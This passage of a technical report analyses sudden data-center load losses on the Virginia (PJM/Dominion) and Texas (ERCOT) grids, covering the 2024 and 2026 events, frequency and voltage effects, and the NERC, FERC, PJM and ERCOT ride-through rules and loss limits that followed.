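According to Bauer, the lost load was spread over 25 to 30 substations and about 60 load points. Individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. Reuters reports that 60 data centers disconnected, which may be the same count, though a load point is not necessarily a whole data center. The largest single loss was less than 6% of the 1,500 MW total, so a planner looking for the worst failure at any one customer would not have found a loss close to that size.

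Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit, or about 246 kilovolts on the 230-kilovolt network, and operators disconnected capacitor banks in the area to bring it back to the normal range.

PJM and Dominion also had to cut power-plant output, Reuters reports. PJM pays certain plants to adjust their output continually on its signal, a service called regulation. Market data in Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* show that the slower form of this service, which mostly comes from conventional plants, increased by 110 MW during that hour, while PJM procured less of the faster form, which suits batteries, than before the loss. The region had only about 400 MW of batteries, compared with nearly 8 GW in Texas. An extra 110 MW is small beside a loss of 1,500 MW, so governors and ordinary instructions to power plants probably accounted for most of the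 cut in output.

The surplus lowered the system-wide price of energy from about $134 to $56.70 per megawatt-hour in the next five-minute interval. Buyers in Northern Virginia had also been paying a congestion charge, which applies when the lines into an area are too full to carry more of the cheaper power from elsewhere. At Beaumeade, a substation next to a data center, that charge fell by about 97% from about $159 per megawatt-hour.

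Grid Status judges that congestion fell far more than it normally would during a thunderstorm like the one passing through, which reduces demand for air conditioning by cooling the air. The data centers had been drawing power through heavily loaded lines, so those lines carried less once the data centers disconnected. Losing the same load in an area that exports power could have increased congestion, because the lines leading out would have had to carry more.

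### How serious the event was

NERC concluded that frequency did not rise enough to cause concern and that voltage did not reach a level that threatened reliability. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with FERC in April 2025, repeats that judgment and adds that such a load loss can occur with little or no notice to system operators.

Other accounts are more alarming. Reuters calls the event a near-miss and reports that operators reduced generation to avoid a worst case of cascading outages. Grid Status writes that the data centers nearly caused a blackout. Neither cites a measurement that contradicts NERC's, and reducing generation is the normal response to a surplus. NERC's review doesn't mention any generators disconnecting or other customers losing power.

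The measurements support NERC, more clearly for frequency than for voltage. Frequency rose less than a tenth of the way to 60.5 Hz, the first generator threshold in the Eastern Interconnection. Voltage came closer to its limit. Assuming it started at 1.02 per unit, the peak used up more than half of the margin to 1.10, where conventional generators may disconnect after one second. This suggests that a loss about twice as large in the same places could have brought local voltage to that point.

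NERC was also worried about larger losses. In its review, it warns that the risk could increase quickly as data-center load grows, and it asks planners to study how much load a fault could remove. John Moura, who directs NERC's reliability assessments, told Reuters that the grid is not designed to withstand the loss of 1,500 MW data centers. The grid withstood a 1,500 MW loss in July 2024, but that loss was spread over at least 25 substations, while a single data center of that size would drop all its load at one location.

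For the data centers, the backup systems worked as intended by moving the servers to another supply. Power Magazine's commentary notes that a data center's own event log does not show the resulting strain on the grid as a problem. An owner who looked only at that log would have had little reason to change the settings.

### Comparison with an ordered cut

The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected all 1,500 MW, and the servers continued on backup power. The event therefore provides no evidence about what happens to AI computing when its power is cut, but it does provide evidence about the grid, because generators have to absorb the same surplus whether a customer transfers to backup or a utility opens a breaker.

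In some ways the July 2024 loss was harder on the grid than an ordered cut of the same size would be. It followed three short circuits, and three more occurred in the next 66 seconds. Short circuits can add to the disturbance by disconnecting generators and other customers' equipment, and an ordered cut doesn't need one to start it. Operators also had no warning in July 2024. Even a few minutes' notice would let them disconnect capacitor banks and make sure that enough power plants had room to reduce their output.

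In other ways the conditions were favorable. The load was divided among many substations, and the loss came on a summer evening, in a month when Dominion set six new demand records. Inertia and generators' room to reduce output are usually greater when demand is high, so the same loss would probably have raised frequency further on a mild spring night. The effect on voltage is less predictable, because utilities tend to have more capacitor banks in service when demand is high, and a sudden loss then can leave more excess reactive power.

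About 1,260 MW of load dropped in a single step during the event, so the grid's response is little evidence of how it would handle a series of smaller losses. *Enhancing Grid Resilience for Giga-Watt Scale Data Centers* (2025), a study prompted by the incident, examines how a test grid would react if large resistors at a substation took over some of the lost demand, so that the generators lost load in stages. Such equipment could spread out a loss even when the data centers all disconnect at once.

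Another advantage of an ordered cut is that its intended size would be known beforehand. Nobody had predicted the July 2024 loss, and such predictions remain difficult. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a specific data center that engineers had finalized and then successfully tested against a new, measured disturbance. The total loss from an ordered cut would still be uncertain. If the cut raised local voltage, other data centers might also transfer to backup power, as some did in July 2026, and the grid would lose more load than the order specified.

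## The larger Virginia loss of July 2026 and the response to it

Data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid again on February 17, 2025, after another transmission fault. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW. According to Utility Dive, NERC gives 1,800 MW for what appears to be the same event and records a separate loss of 428 MW that month. The American Public Power Association reports that in 2025 NERC counted many cases in which data centers cut their grid demand by more than 100 MW, and two in which they cut it by more than 1,000 MW. The February 17 loss was presumably one of those two.

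The next big loss in Virginia, on July 22, 2026, was more than twice as large. A 230-kilovolt line failed at 7:56 a.m., and within two minutes about 3,800 MW of data-center load had moved to backup power. Dominion's part of the grid lost 22% of its demand, and PJM as a whole lost nearly 4%. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history. On the public record, it was also the first of the Virginia events in which the loss of some data centers caused others to disconnect from the grid.

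### A loose conductor and six short circuits

Line 2031 carries each of its three phases on a pair of conductors. One conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it to a tower, and two phases short-circuited just outside the Round Table substation. Dominion's preliminary explanation, in slides it presented with Wharton in August, is that badly tightened bolts at a joint had made the sleeve overheat. Crews inspected the line's remaining bolts and found nothing wrong.

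Breakers cleared the short circuit in two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), then repeatedly reclosed to put the line back into service. The fault was still there each time, so the area had six short circuits in 81 seconds. Their timing almost exactly matched July 2024. In both years, the second came within about a second of the first, and the others came roughly 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first. This suggests that Dominion was still using the same reclosing sequence, although NERC had raised the issue after the 2024 loss.

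Dominion's timeline runs as follows:

| Time (a.m.) | Seconds after fault | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | 0 | Line faults, recloses at once and trips again |
| 7:56:10 | 1 | Three capacitor banks switch |
| 7:56:25 | 16 | Round Table end recloses and trips |
| 7:56:30 | 21 | Enterprise end recloses and trips |
| 7:56:33 | 24 | First load loss, 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 | 76 | Round Table end recloses and locks out |
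| 7:57:30 | 81 | Enterprise end recloses and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | 91 | Second load loss, 1,099 MW; a capacitor bank disconnects |
| 7:57:54 | 105 | A capacitor bank disconnects |
| 7:58:14 | 125 | A capacitor bank disconnects |
| 7:59:05 | 176 | A reactor connects |
| 7:59:55 | 226 | A reactor connects |

Dip counting caused the 2024 loss, but it isn't certain that it caused the first loss in 2026. The third dip came at 7:56:25, and Dominion logged the loss eight seconds later, a gap that metering delays could explain. PJM attributes the transfers only to the data centers' likely "voltage ride-through performance", which covers counting schemes and any other sensitive setting. Some sites probably transferred earlier, because three capacitor banks switched one second after the first fault. Their overvoltage protection presumably disconnected them, and voltage is unlikely to have been high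 by then unless some load had already dropped.

The losses came from two clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, whose highest recorded loads are about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW. The July loss equals about 60% of the sum of those peaks, which occurred at different times. The clusters were probably drawing less than that sum on a July morning, so well over half of their load may have left the grid.

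Dominion also noted that one data center fed current back into the fault three times. It did not explain how, but a site with its own generators or rotating machines can supply power as well as draw it.

### The second wave

A data center's protection system responds to high voltage as well as low. When the first 2,970 MW of load dropped off the grid, local voltage rose. According to PJM, Brian Starling, who directs Dominion's system operations center, told a PJM committee that this high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of data-center load to switch to backup power.

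The second wave was 37% as large as the first. A chain reaction like this dies out if each wave is smaller than the one before. If every wave were 37% of the previous one, the total loss would be about 1.6 times the initial one. If each wave were at least as large as the one before, the waves would continue until hardly any sensitive load remained.

In practice the ratio would change from wave to wave, depending on how many of the remaining sites have thresholds just above the present voltage and how quickly capacitor banks disconnect and generators absorb reactive power. Dominion's timeline contains no third wave, which is reassuring for a first loss of about 3,000 MW. A larger first loss would raise voltage further and might reach the thresholds of many more sites.

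High voltage in a cluster of data centers increases the surplus by removing load, whereas high frequency disconnects generators, which reduces the surplus, at least at first.

A planner's estimate of the load a fault would remove directly is therefore only a minimum for the total loss. The same is true of an ordered cut at the same substations. If neighboring data centers disconnected in response, their servers would keep running on backup power, so the grid would lose more load without any more computing stopping.

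### How the grid responded

Grid operators measure their imbalance with area control error (ACE), the difference between the actual and scheduled flow of power out of their area, adjusted for how far frequency is from 60 Hz. A positive value means the area has too much generation. PJM's ACE was -246 MW at 7:55:45 and +3,928 MW a minute later, a swing of 4,174 MW.

The 3,185 MW jump in exports accounts for about three-quarters of that swing. Most of the rest is probably the frequency adjustment, which would also explain why ACE peaked slightly above the amount of load lost. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. The rise was about twice that of July 2024, and the load lost was roughly two and a half times as large.

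NERC gives a grid operator 30 minutes to bring its area control error (ACE) back within a set limit. PJM did so within nine minutes by ordering power plants to reduce their output. Henry says that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal after such a large change in power flow. In July 2024, frequency settled in about four minutes.

Voltage control required equipment closer to the data centers. Dominion's timeline lists six capacitor banks. Some disconnected automatically on high voltage, and operators took further action manually. The last bank was out of service about two minutes after the fault, and two reactors came into service after that. Generators also helped by shifting toward absorbing reactive power.

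Customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, whereas much of the load lost in July 2024 stayed off the grid for hours. Restoring 3,800 MW in half an hour means adding more than 120 MW a minute on average. Power plants that had just reduced their output had to raise it again.

### Conflicts in the record

Published totals for the July 2026 loss differ by about a third:

| Load lost | Basis |
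|---|---|
| Roughly 3,000 MW | Henry's account |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in PJM's total load between 7:55:40 and 7:56:45 |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in the Dominion zone's load between 7:56 and 7:57 |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two waves in Dominion's timeline |

The lowest figure is close to the 2,970 MW of the first wave and probably leaves out the second. The highest adds the two waves, which overstates the load missing at any one moment if some sites had returned to the grid before the second. PJM's usual figure of about 3,800 MW and its later "nearly 3.9 GW" match the two measured falls in load. The measured falls are the better guide to the imbalance generators had to absorb, although they also include ordinary changes in other customers' demand.

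The timing of the second wave is less certain. Dominion puts it at 7:57:40, 67 seconds after the first. PJM places the whole event at 7:56, and its total load reached its low point at 7:56:45, 12 seconds after Dominion's time for the first wave. ACE and exports were also at their highest marked values at 7:56:45. PJM's load had already fallen by 3,779 MW by then, which is hard to reconcile with a further loss of 1,099 MW almost a minute later.

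PJM's readings seem more convincing on this point because three quantities agree, though all three may come from the same metering system. If the readings are right, the second wave came before the last two short circuits, so the voltage dips from those short circuits cannot have caused it. That would strengthen the case that high voltage caused it. It would also mean that operators had only seconds between the waves, too little time to switch anything by hand. If Dominion's time is right, the second wave came 10 seconds after the final short circuit, and the last dips may have contributed.

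Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026. As of early December, neither a final report from Dominion nor a NERC review of the event appears to be public. NERC took six months to publish its review of the July 2024 loss, so a similar one might appear in early 2027. The account of the second wave is so far based on preliminary findings.

### How dangerous it was

PJM's descriptions of the event grew more alarming. In August, PJM reported no significant reliability impacts on the grid. In September, PJM (2026) wrote that there had been no "unresolvable" impacts, and David Souder, its head of system operations, told members that this type of operation was unsustainable. In November, PJM (2026) wrote that the scale and speed of the transfer had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid", even though its control center had managed them safely.

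These statements can all be true, because a grid can come through a dangerous event without damage. In August PJM was explaining how its operators had handled the loss, while in November it was asking FERC to approve new rules. The slightly higher total is the only measurement in the November announcement that makes the event look worse than it did in August.

The measurements fit the August description of the outcome. Frequency stayed far below the level at which generators may disconnect, the line's protection worked, and neither PJM nor Dominion mentions other customers losing power. The November warning is reasonable as a judgment about larger losses. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing load and forecasts that up to 30 GW more could arrive by 2030. In 2026, a routine fault led to the loss of about 3.8 GW, some of which dropped because of the fault's effect on voltage, without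 any decision by an operator.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, compared the data centers to wind and solar plants, whose inverters had also disconnected during minor disturbances because of sensitive settings. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. According to Power Magazine's commentary, the plants eventually came under mandatory standards, and data centers can be expected to follow.

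### NERC's alert and FERC's orders

Regulators had begun to act before the July 2026 loss. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, the month after the first big loss in Virginia. It later asked utilities and grid operators how they were handling these customers, and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

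On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the strongest of its three levels. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for utilities, planners and grid operators. Recipients had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for failing to carry out the actions.

Under the alert, planners should collect each site's backup-power settings, its expected ramp rates and the conditions under which it would reconnect. They should also identify faults that could remove enough computing load to violate planning limits, and tell grid operators how many megawatts could be lost. Utilities should install fault recorders and, where possible, test new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal with the computing equipment running. NERC also wants operators to communicate directly with data centers and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.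 A grid operator would need that direct communication to have its customers carry out a halt instead of opening breakers itself.

The alert is weaker on the kind of loss that Virginia experienced. In it, NERC calls on planners and utilities to make sure that normally cleared faults do not cut off computing load, but excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves, which made up all the load lost in July 2026. For these, NERC asks utilities to work with customers, where possible, to improve ride-through up to the limits of the equipment.

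In an order of June 18, FERC then asked whether PJM's tariff, the rulebook for using its grid, dealt adequately with large loads. FERC was concerned that the tariff had no ride-through requirements or limits on ramp rates. FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

A second order, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), was dated July 16, six days before the largest loss. It directed NERC to file its first mandatory standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026, and a work plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC had already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC wrote that the growth of data centers called for more certainty than a voluntary timeline could give.

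The order addressed a basic gap in NERC's authority. NERC's standards bind only the companies on its register, such as utilities, power-plant owners and grid operators, and data centers were not on it. NERC could therefore require a generator, but not a data center, to stay connected during a voltage dip. To change this, it drafted new registration categories for companies that own or operate large computing sites.

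The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. In the May alert, NERC had been considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

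As Wharton described the drafts in August, these first standards would oblige utilities to set connection requirements for computing sites and planners to specify the data they need about tripping, ride-through and recovery. They will not require data centers to ride through faults, but NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. Henry reports that a NERC working group's draft white paper on those requirements recommends starting from the rule Texas has already adopted.

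### PJM's ride-through proposal

On November 16, before the national standard was in place, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more, effective January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before they could connect and operate. Existing sites would have one year from the effective date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later, so a data center already running could keep its present settings until January 2028.

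The details come from an earlier version, PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, and may have changed before the filing. It set these minimum times for staying connected:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No limit |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds |
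| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

A site could reduce its demand during a voltage dip, but it would have to restore at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds after voltage recovered. It would also have to stay connected indefinitely at frequencies up to 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds between 61.2 and 61.8 Hz. Frequency did not come near 61.2 Hz in any of the recorded Virginia events.

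The draft also bans schemes that switch a site to backup power solely because a certain number of voltage dips have occurred. A site whose equipment needs such a scheme must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The sequences of July 2024 and July 2026 each consisted of six short circuits in about 82 seconds, just within that limit. Dominion similarly requires large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds each.

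Other utilities require less. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that American Electric Power, which also operates within PJM, requires large customers to ride through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances. A site that met only that minimum could still disconnect during the third disturbance. PJM's proposal would set a common minimum, and utilities could impose stricter rules.

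PJM says its standards would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centers had been following them, and the evidence supports this. Each fault lasted at most about 50 milliseconds, and the standards would require a site to tolerate even the deepest dip for five times that long. Keeping the first 2,970 MW connected would also have prevented most of the voltage rise that caused the second wave.

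Some load could still disconnect under these rules. Cooling equipment may disconnect whenever voltage falls below 0.35 per unit, and PJM would exclude it when checking whether a site has recovered 90% of its load. Voltage fell as low as 0.25 per unit in July 2024, so a comparable fault could remove cooling load. The 50 MW threshold may also exclude smaller sites. The individual losses in July 2024 averaged about 25 MW, although several may have occurred at a single larger site.

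The proposal would make an ordered cut less likely to grow beyond its intended size through a second wave of disconnections, because data centers would have to keep drawing power while voltage was below 1.10 per unit. Above 1.10, they would have to stay connected for only one second, which is also the minimum for generators just above that voltage. If a large cut pushed local voltage past 1.10 for longer than that, both data centers and generators could disconnect without breaking the rules.

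### Costs and limits for data centers

Engineers gave data centers sensitive settings because a transfer to batteries costs the owner practically nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers can be very expensive, according to Shalin Savalia, who works on power systems at Amazon Web Services and wrote Power Magazine's commentary in a personal capacity. Owners chose their thresholds when the industry was too small for such transfers to affect the grid.

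Riding through a fault lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Some sites would need only new settings to do this. Others depend on firmware that the manufacturer never meant to be adjusted in this way, or would need design changes that take several years. Savalia writes that part of the existing fleet cannot ride through faults and that owners should disclose this before a planning study reveals it.

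That is hard to reconcile with a one-year deadline. PJM acknowledged the problem in its September draft, noting that it was exploring extensions. The draft would also let PJM demand compliance within 90 days from a site that contributes to cascading loss of load or other serious problems, though PJM was considering flexibility there too. It is unclear how many sites could meet either deadline, because no public inventory shows what the installed equipment can do.

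Who should pay is also in dispute. An opinion article in Utility Dive argues that regulators should charge a facility for any extra reserves, voltage support or protection changes that its size or behavior makes necessary. Savalia's commentary accepts that data centers have to change, but asks utilities in return to publish the reclosing sequences on the lines that serve them, since nobody can coordinate settings with a sequence they haven't seen. It also asks planners to use a site's documented ride-through capability in their studies instead of a pessimistic default. Savalia's employer would have to meet the new rules, but the requests are reasonable on technical grounds, given that Dominion's lines went through nearly the same sequence in 2024 and 2026.

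Savalia also wants data centers to return to the grid in a controlled order, because a large load that comes back without warning creates a new imbalance. PJM's proposal covers the first seconds after a fault but sets no general limit on how fast a site may drop or restore its demand. Egan and Choi say PJM's target for developing ramp-rate requirements is the first quarter of 2027.

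## Texas: recorded losses and simulated limits

ERCOT estimates that the Texas grid could safely lose at most 3,200 MW of load at once, less than the 3,800 MW that dropped off PJM's grid in July 2026. Texas has its own interconnection, with less inertia than the Eastern one and almost nowhere to send surplus power, so a loss of the same size raises its frequency four to six times as much. Texas RE reports that demand in Texas peaked at 83,876 MW in the summer of 2025, less than PJM alone was serving just before the July 2026 loss.

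The Texas losses that ERCOT has described in detail were at most half the size of the limit. The limit itself comes from simulation.

### The December 2022 loss in West Texas

At 3:50 a.m. on December 7, 2022, a circuit breaker in West Texas failed during a short circuit across all three phases. The fault lasted 19 cycles, about a third of a second, instead of the usual three or four. Voltage sagged over a wide area and about 1,560 MW of load dropped off, according to *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer (Gravois, 2025). Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover.

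The loss was spread across more than 370 customers in the Far West region, only 41 of which cut their demand by more than 10 MW. The largest group Gravois identifies was oil and gas, where 24 facilities dropped about 420 MW. Ten large sites that run on power electronics, a category that includes crypto mines and data centers, dropped 162 MW, or 39% of what they had been drawing. Computing accounted for at most about a tenth of the loss.

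The event is the best measurement of how the Texas grid absorbs a surplus, but it is weak evidence of how computing sites respond to ordinary faults. ERCOT explained in its mid-2025 *FAQ* for market participants that a voltage sag this long makes all kinds of equipment cut their demand.

### Smaller losses since 2023

To find load losses that followed ordinary faults, Gravois searched for times when the large loads monitored by ERCOT fell by more than 100 MW just as instruments recorded a fault and a frequency spike. Gravois found 24 such events between November 2023 and May 2025, all involving crypto mines.

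The largest loss came on May 22, 2024, when three-phase faults on 345-kilovolt lines in Central Texas removed 432 MW, two-thirds of what four mines were drawing. Another three-phase fault that August removed about two-thirds of the load at two of the mines. Six single-phase faults in the same area removed only 17% to 40% of the load. A three-phase fault lowers the voltage on every conductor, so it affects equipment that a single-phase fault does not.

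Mines also responded differently to the same voltage dip. On April 6, 2024, three mines in Far West Texas dropped their entire load, while a neighboring mine with the same measured voltage dropped less than a quarter of its load. Gravois suspects that some sites have protection that reacts when the three phases become unbalanced.

NERC (2026) announced a review of such incidents in January 2026. The review covers events from January 2023 to September 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Report Discusses Crypto Ride-through in Texas* (2026). PJM's Wharton summarizes the findings in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews* (2026). In 26 events, crypto mines cut 17% to 95% of their demand after normally cleared faults, typically when voltage fell to about 0.7 per unit. Changes at the mines might help them ride through single-phase faults but are unlikely to solve the problem for multi-phase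 faults.

Crypto mines typically have no batteries or backup generators, so their machines lose power when the mines drop off the grid, unlike the servers in Virginia. The mines also restart in several stages, so they take longer to return than a battery-backed site that switches back automatically.

A more recent event shows that the size of the load loss does not always determine how far frequency moves. On July 4, 2026, four faults in quick succession hit a 345-kilovolt line near Odessa. *Recent Generator Ride-Through Events* (Moore and Valles, 2026) reports that about 370 MW of load and roughly 214 MW of wind, solar or battery output dropped off. Frequency swung between 59.969 and 60.20 Hz within about 20 seconds.

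At the ratio recorded in December 2022, a loss of 370 MW of load should have raised frequency by about 0.06 Hz, even if no generation had been lost. Frequency rose more than three times that much. Moore and Valles report that batteries overreacted to the frequency swings, which may account for much of the difference. Their preliminary findings suggest that the batteries' speed, which makes them useful against a surplus, can also enlarge the swings if their controls respond too strongly.

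### How ERCOT set its limit

A planning rule under consideration in December 2024 would have limited the load lost in any single failure to 1,000 MW, according to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2024). Market participants questioned the same figure in a related rule on connecting large customers. ERCOT replied that the figure came from an existing study and that newer studies were under way, according to its *ROS Report* (2025).

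The first of these produced a limit of 2,600 MW. ERCOT searched its operating records for the moment when the grid had been least able to absorb a surplus, and chose 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024. Inertia was moderate then, but downward reserve, the part of a grid's foot room that can respond to high frequency, was the lowest ERCOT had found. Batteries supplied 582 MW of that reserve. ERCOT did not simply use the hour with the lowest inertia, because inertia is usually low when wind and solar output is high, and those plants can cut their output quickly.

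ERCOT then simulated sudden losses of load in that historical case, with the generators and lines as they had been. It assumed that the lost load stayed off.

Judging by the December 2022 event, a loss of 2,600 MW would raise frequency to about 60.4 Hz. That is 0.2 Hz below the level at which generators in Texas may begin to disconnect, so the limit appears to leave some margin, although one event can't confirm that margin.

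By June 2026 the limit had risen to 3,200 MW. ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026), filed that month, cite a December 2025 analysis for the new limit but do not explain the increase. The most likely reason is that the grid had changed. The first study left out every power plant and battery built after March 2024, and ERCOT had said it would extend the work to more recent cases. More batteries would mean more downward reserve. If ERCOT allowed the same rise in frequency as before, the new limit implies a grid that is almost a quarter stiffer. ERCOT could also have raised the limit by allowing frequency to rise further.

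Market participants objected to basing a limit on the worst case. They asked whether the grid conditions ERCOT had studied represented the worst 5% of hours or the worst 1%. ERCOT replied that it had used the most limiting case it could find and would provide data on other conditions later. Participants also asked whether the study allowed for load that returns after a few seconds, as it does at many battery-backed data centers, but the study did not.

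ERCOT has since accepted part of this criticism. In ERCOT's August *PGRR Comments* (2026), the proposed planning rule excludes load that drops off only momentarily, and ERCOT would review the limit at least every two years. Planners would still have to test the limit under at least one off-peak condition, when the grid has less room to absorb a surplus.

A limit that has to hold all year should be based on a bad hour, because a fault can occur at any time. A bad hour is less suitable for judging a deliberate cut, which can sometimes be timed. In an hour with plenty of downward reserve, the grid could probably lose more than 3,200 MW for the same rise in frequency, though an emergency might require the cut in a worse hour.

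### Four groups of loads that could exceed it

ERCOT also studied how much load a single fault could remove. Cheng (2026) presented the results in May in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*. The study covered about 20 GW of large loads and used a 2028 planning case. ERCOT's engineers simulated a normally cleared three-phase fault at 147 points on the network, one at a time, and recorded which loads would disconnect.

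They found four groups that could each lose more than 3,200 MW in one disturbance:

| Group | Main location | Approved capacity (MW) | Simulated loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North Central Texas | 6,684 | 5,957 |
| 2 | North Central Texas | 6,510 | 5,791 |
| 3 | Far West and West Texas | 5,760 | 5,438 |
| 4 | Far West and West Texas | 6,141 | 5,914 |

The four losses can't be added together because the groups must overlap. Their approved capacities total about 25 GW, more than the whole study covered. Even one of these losses would be serious. At the December 2022 ratio, losing 5,900 MW would raise frequency to about 60.9 Hz, assuming the remaining plants had enough room to cut their output.

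These figures assume that every site was drawing its full approved capacity. None of the groups had reached 3,200 MW of actual consumption when ERCOT published the results, and *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) reported the same in June. Market participants had already asked why ERCOT did not use the sites' own schedules for increasing demand, and ERCOT answered that those schedules weren't binding.

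The groups may pass the limit well before they reach full consumption. If all the sites in a group increased their consumption together, the simulated loss would pass 3,200 MW once they were drawing between 54% and 59% of their approved capacity. Data centers in Texas had reached about half of theirs by February 2025, according to Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, and many large sites take years to reach full demand.

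### Why simulated losses are larger than recorded ones

In mid-2025, market participants pointed to a large gap between ERCOT's simulations and its records. The largest loss of electronic load ERCOT had recorded after a fault was 432 MW, but an earlier ERCOT study had found that a single fault in West Texas could remove 1,500 to 2,500 MW.

ERCOT gave two main reasons why the simulated losses were larger than the recorded ones. The study assumed that sites in the region were drawing all of their approved 3,055 MW, and it placed a three-phase fault on the 345-kilovolt network where it would affect the most load. No such fault had recently occurred at such a location. The records support this explanation, because the simulated loss was 49% to 82% of the load and the three-phase faults of 2024 removed a similar share, about two-thirds, at the mines they affected.

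Simulation is the only way to study a fault that has not yet happened, or a cluster of data centers that is not yet running at full power. It also lets engineers change one setting and repeat the same fault, which they cannot do with a real event. But the result depends on what they know about each site. ERCOT has warned owners that it may assume poor ride-through if they do not supply their settings, and that assumption would make the simulated loss too large.

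Recorded events reveal behavior that was missing from the model. Three of the Far West mines disconnected completely during single-phase faults, although the average voltage across the three phases stayed above 0.8 per unit. A model that used this average and a threshold of 0.7 would have kept them connected and underestimated the lost load. Gravois notes that some sites may have protection that ERCOT cannot see and that its models omit. Engineers also had to learn about the batteries' overreaction in July 2026 from an actual disturbance.

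The evidence does not include a 3,200 MW loss on the real Texas grid. The largest well-documented loss was about half that size, so engineers have to extrapolate to larger ones.

### What new grid equipment could fix

ERCOT simulated conditions in 2030 and 2031 to test whether better transmission equipment would keep more computing load connected (Kang, 2025, *Status Updates*). The simulations included 15.2 GW of large electronic loads, with 11.3 GW in and around West Texas and the Panhandle. The model disconnected a site if its voltage stayed below 0.7 per unit for 20 milliseconds, and did not reconnect it.

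The engineers tested more than 640 fault events and selected over 30 for closer study. Fifteen of these removed more load than the 2,600 MW limit at the time, and the worst removed 6,452 MW. They then repeated the faults with different equipment. One option was synchronous condensers, spinning machines that support voltage but generate no power. Another was E-STATCOMs, electronic devices with some energy storage that support voltage much faster.

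| Change to the grid or the loads | Events above 2,600 MW | Worst event (MW) | Another severe event (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6,452 | 5,152 |
| 5 more synchronous condensers | 14 | 6,451 | 5,151 |
| 152 E-STATCOMs | 4 | 2,428 | 4,844 |
| 387 E-STATCOMs | 4 | 2,428 | 2,690 |
| Loads wait 70 milliseconds before disconnecting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 387 devices would be installed at every 345-kilovolt substation in the study area and supply 77,400 MVAR. Kang calls the quantities "absurd" in the slides. Even with the devices, losses in some events stayed above 2,600 MW, although all fell below the later limit of 3,200 MW.

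Lengthening the delay worked much better because breakers normally clear a three-phase fault within three or four cycles, or 50 to 67 milliseconds. The fault pulls nearby voltage down almost immediately, so sites with a 20-millisecond delay disconnect while the fault is still present. If they wait 70 milliseconds, the voltage has recovered before their protection acts. New transmission lines don't solve the problem either, because they strengthen the grid but also bring more sites electrically close to the fault.

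ERCOT also studied paying generators and batteries to cut their output very quickly when frequency rises. In its June 2026 comments, it concluded that this service would raise the tolerable loss only slightly for the effort involved. This result matters more for an ordered cut than the voltage tests do, because longer delays and voltage support keep sites connected during a fault but would do little about the surplus generation if a utility deliberately opened the breakers.

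### Operating limits and conditions on new sites

Since neither equipment nor faster reserves would be enough, ERCOT plans to limit how much vulnerable load can run in one area. In a June notice, ERCOT said it might impose an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit if a group of these loads consumed, or was about to consume, more than 3,200 MW. NERC uses this category for limits that operators must respect to avoid instability or cascading outages. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) reported that ERCOT was reviewing four such limits and that more might be needed as computing load grows.

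To stay within a limit, ERCOT could order sites in the group to reduce their demand, but it would have to do so before a fault occurs because the sites would disconnect within a fraction of a second. A site that can ride through a voltage dip may still count toward the total, since a fault can take out the line that feeds it. Under Cheng's preliminary scheme, if one fault could cut off an 800 MW site of this kind, ERCOT would limit nearby vulnerable sites to a combined 2,400 MW.

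Since February 2026, every planned large load has also had to go through a quarterly stability assessment before it first draws power. If the assessment shows that a new site could raise the potential loss above 3,200 MW, ERCOT will allow the connection only with an operating limit. A separate rule bars new projects from using a connection that would let one failure directly cut off more than 1,000 MW.

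For the longer term, ERCOT's proposed planning rule would have utilities first look for grid improvements costing less than $200 million. If those were insufficient, ERCOT could approve less load in the area, and it would order demand reductions if the problem appeared outside a connection study.

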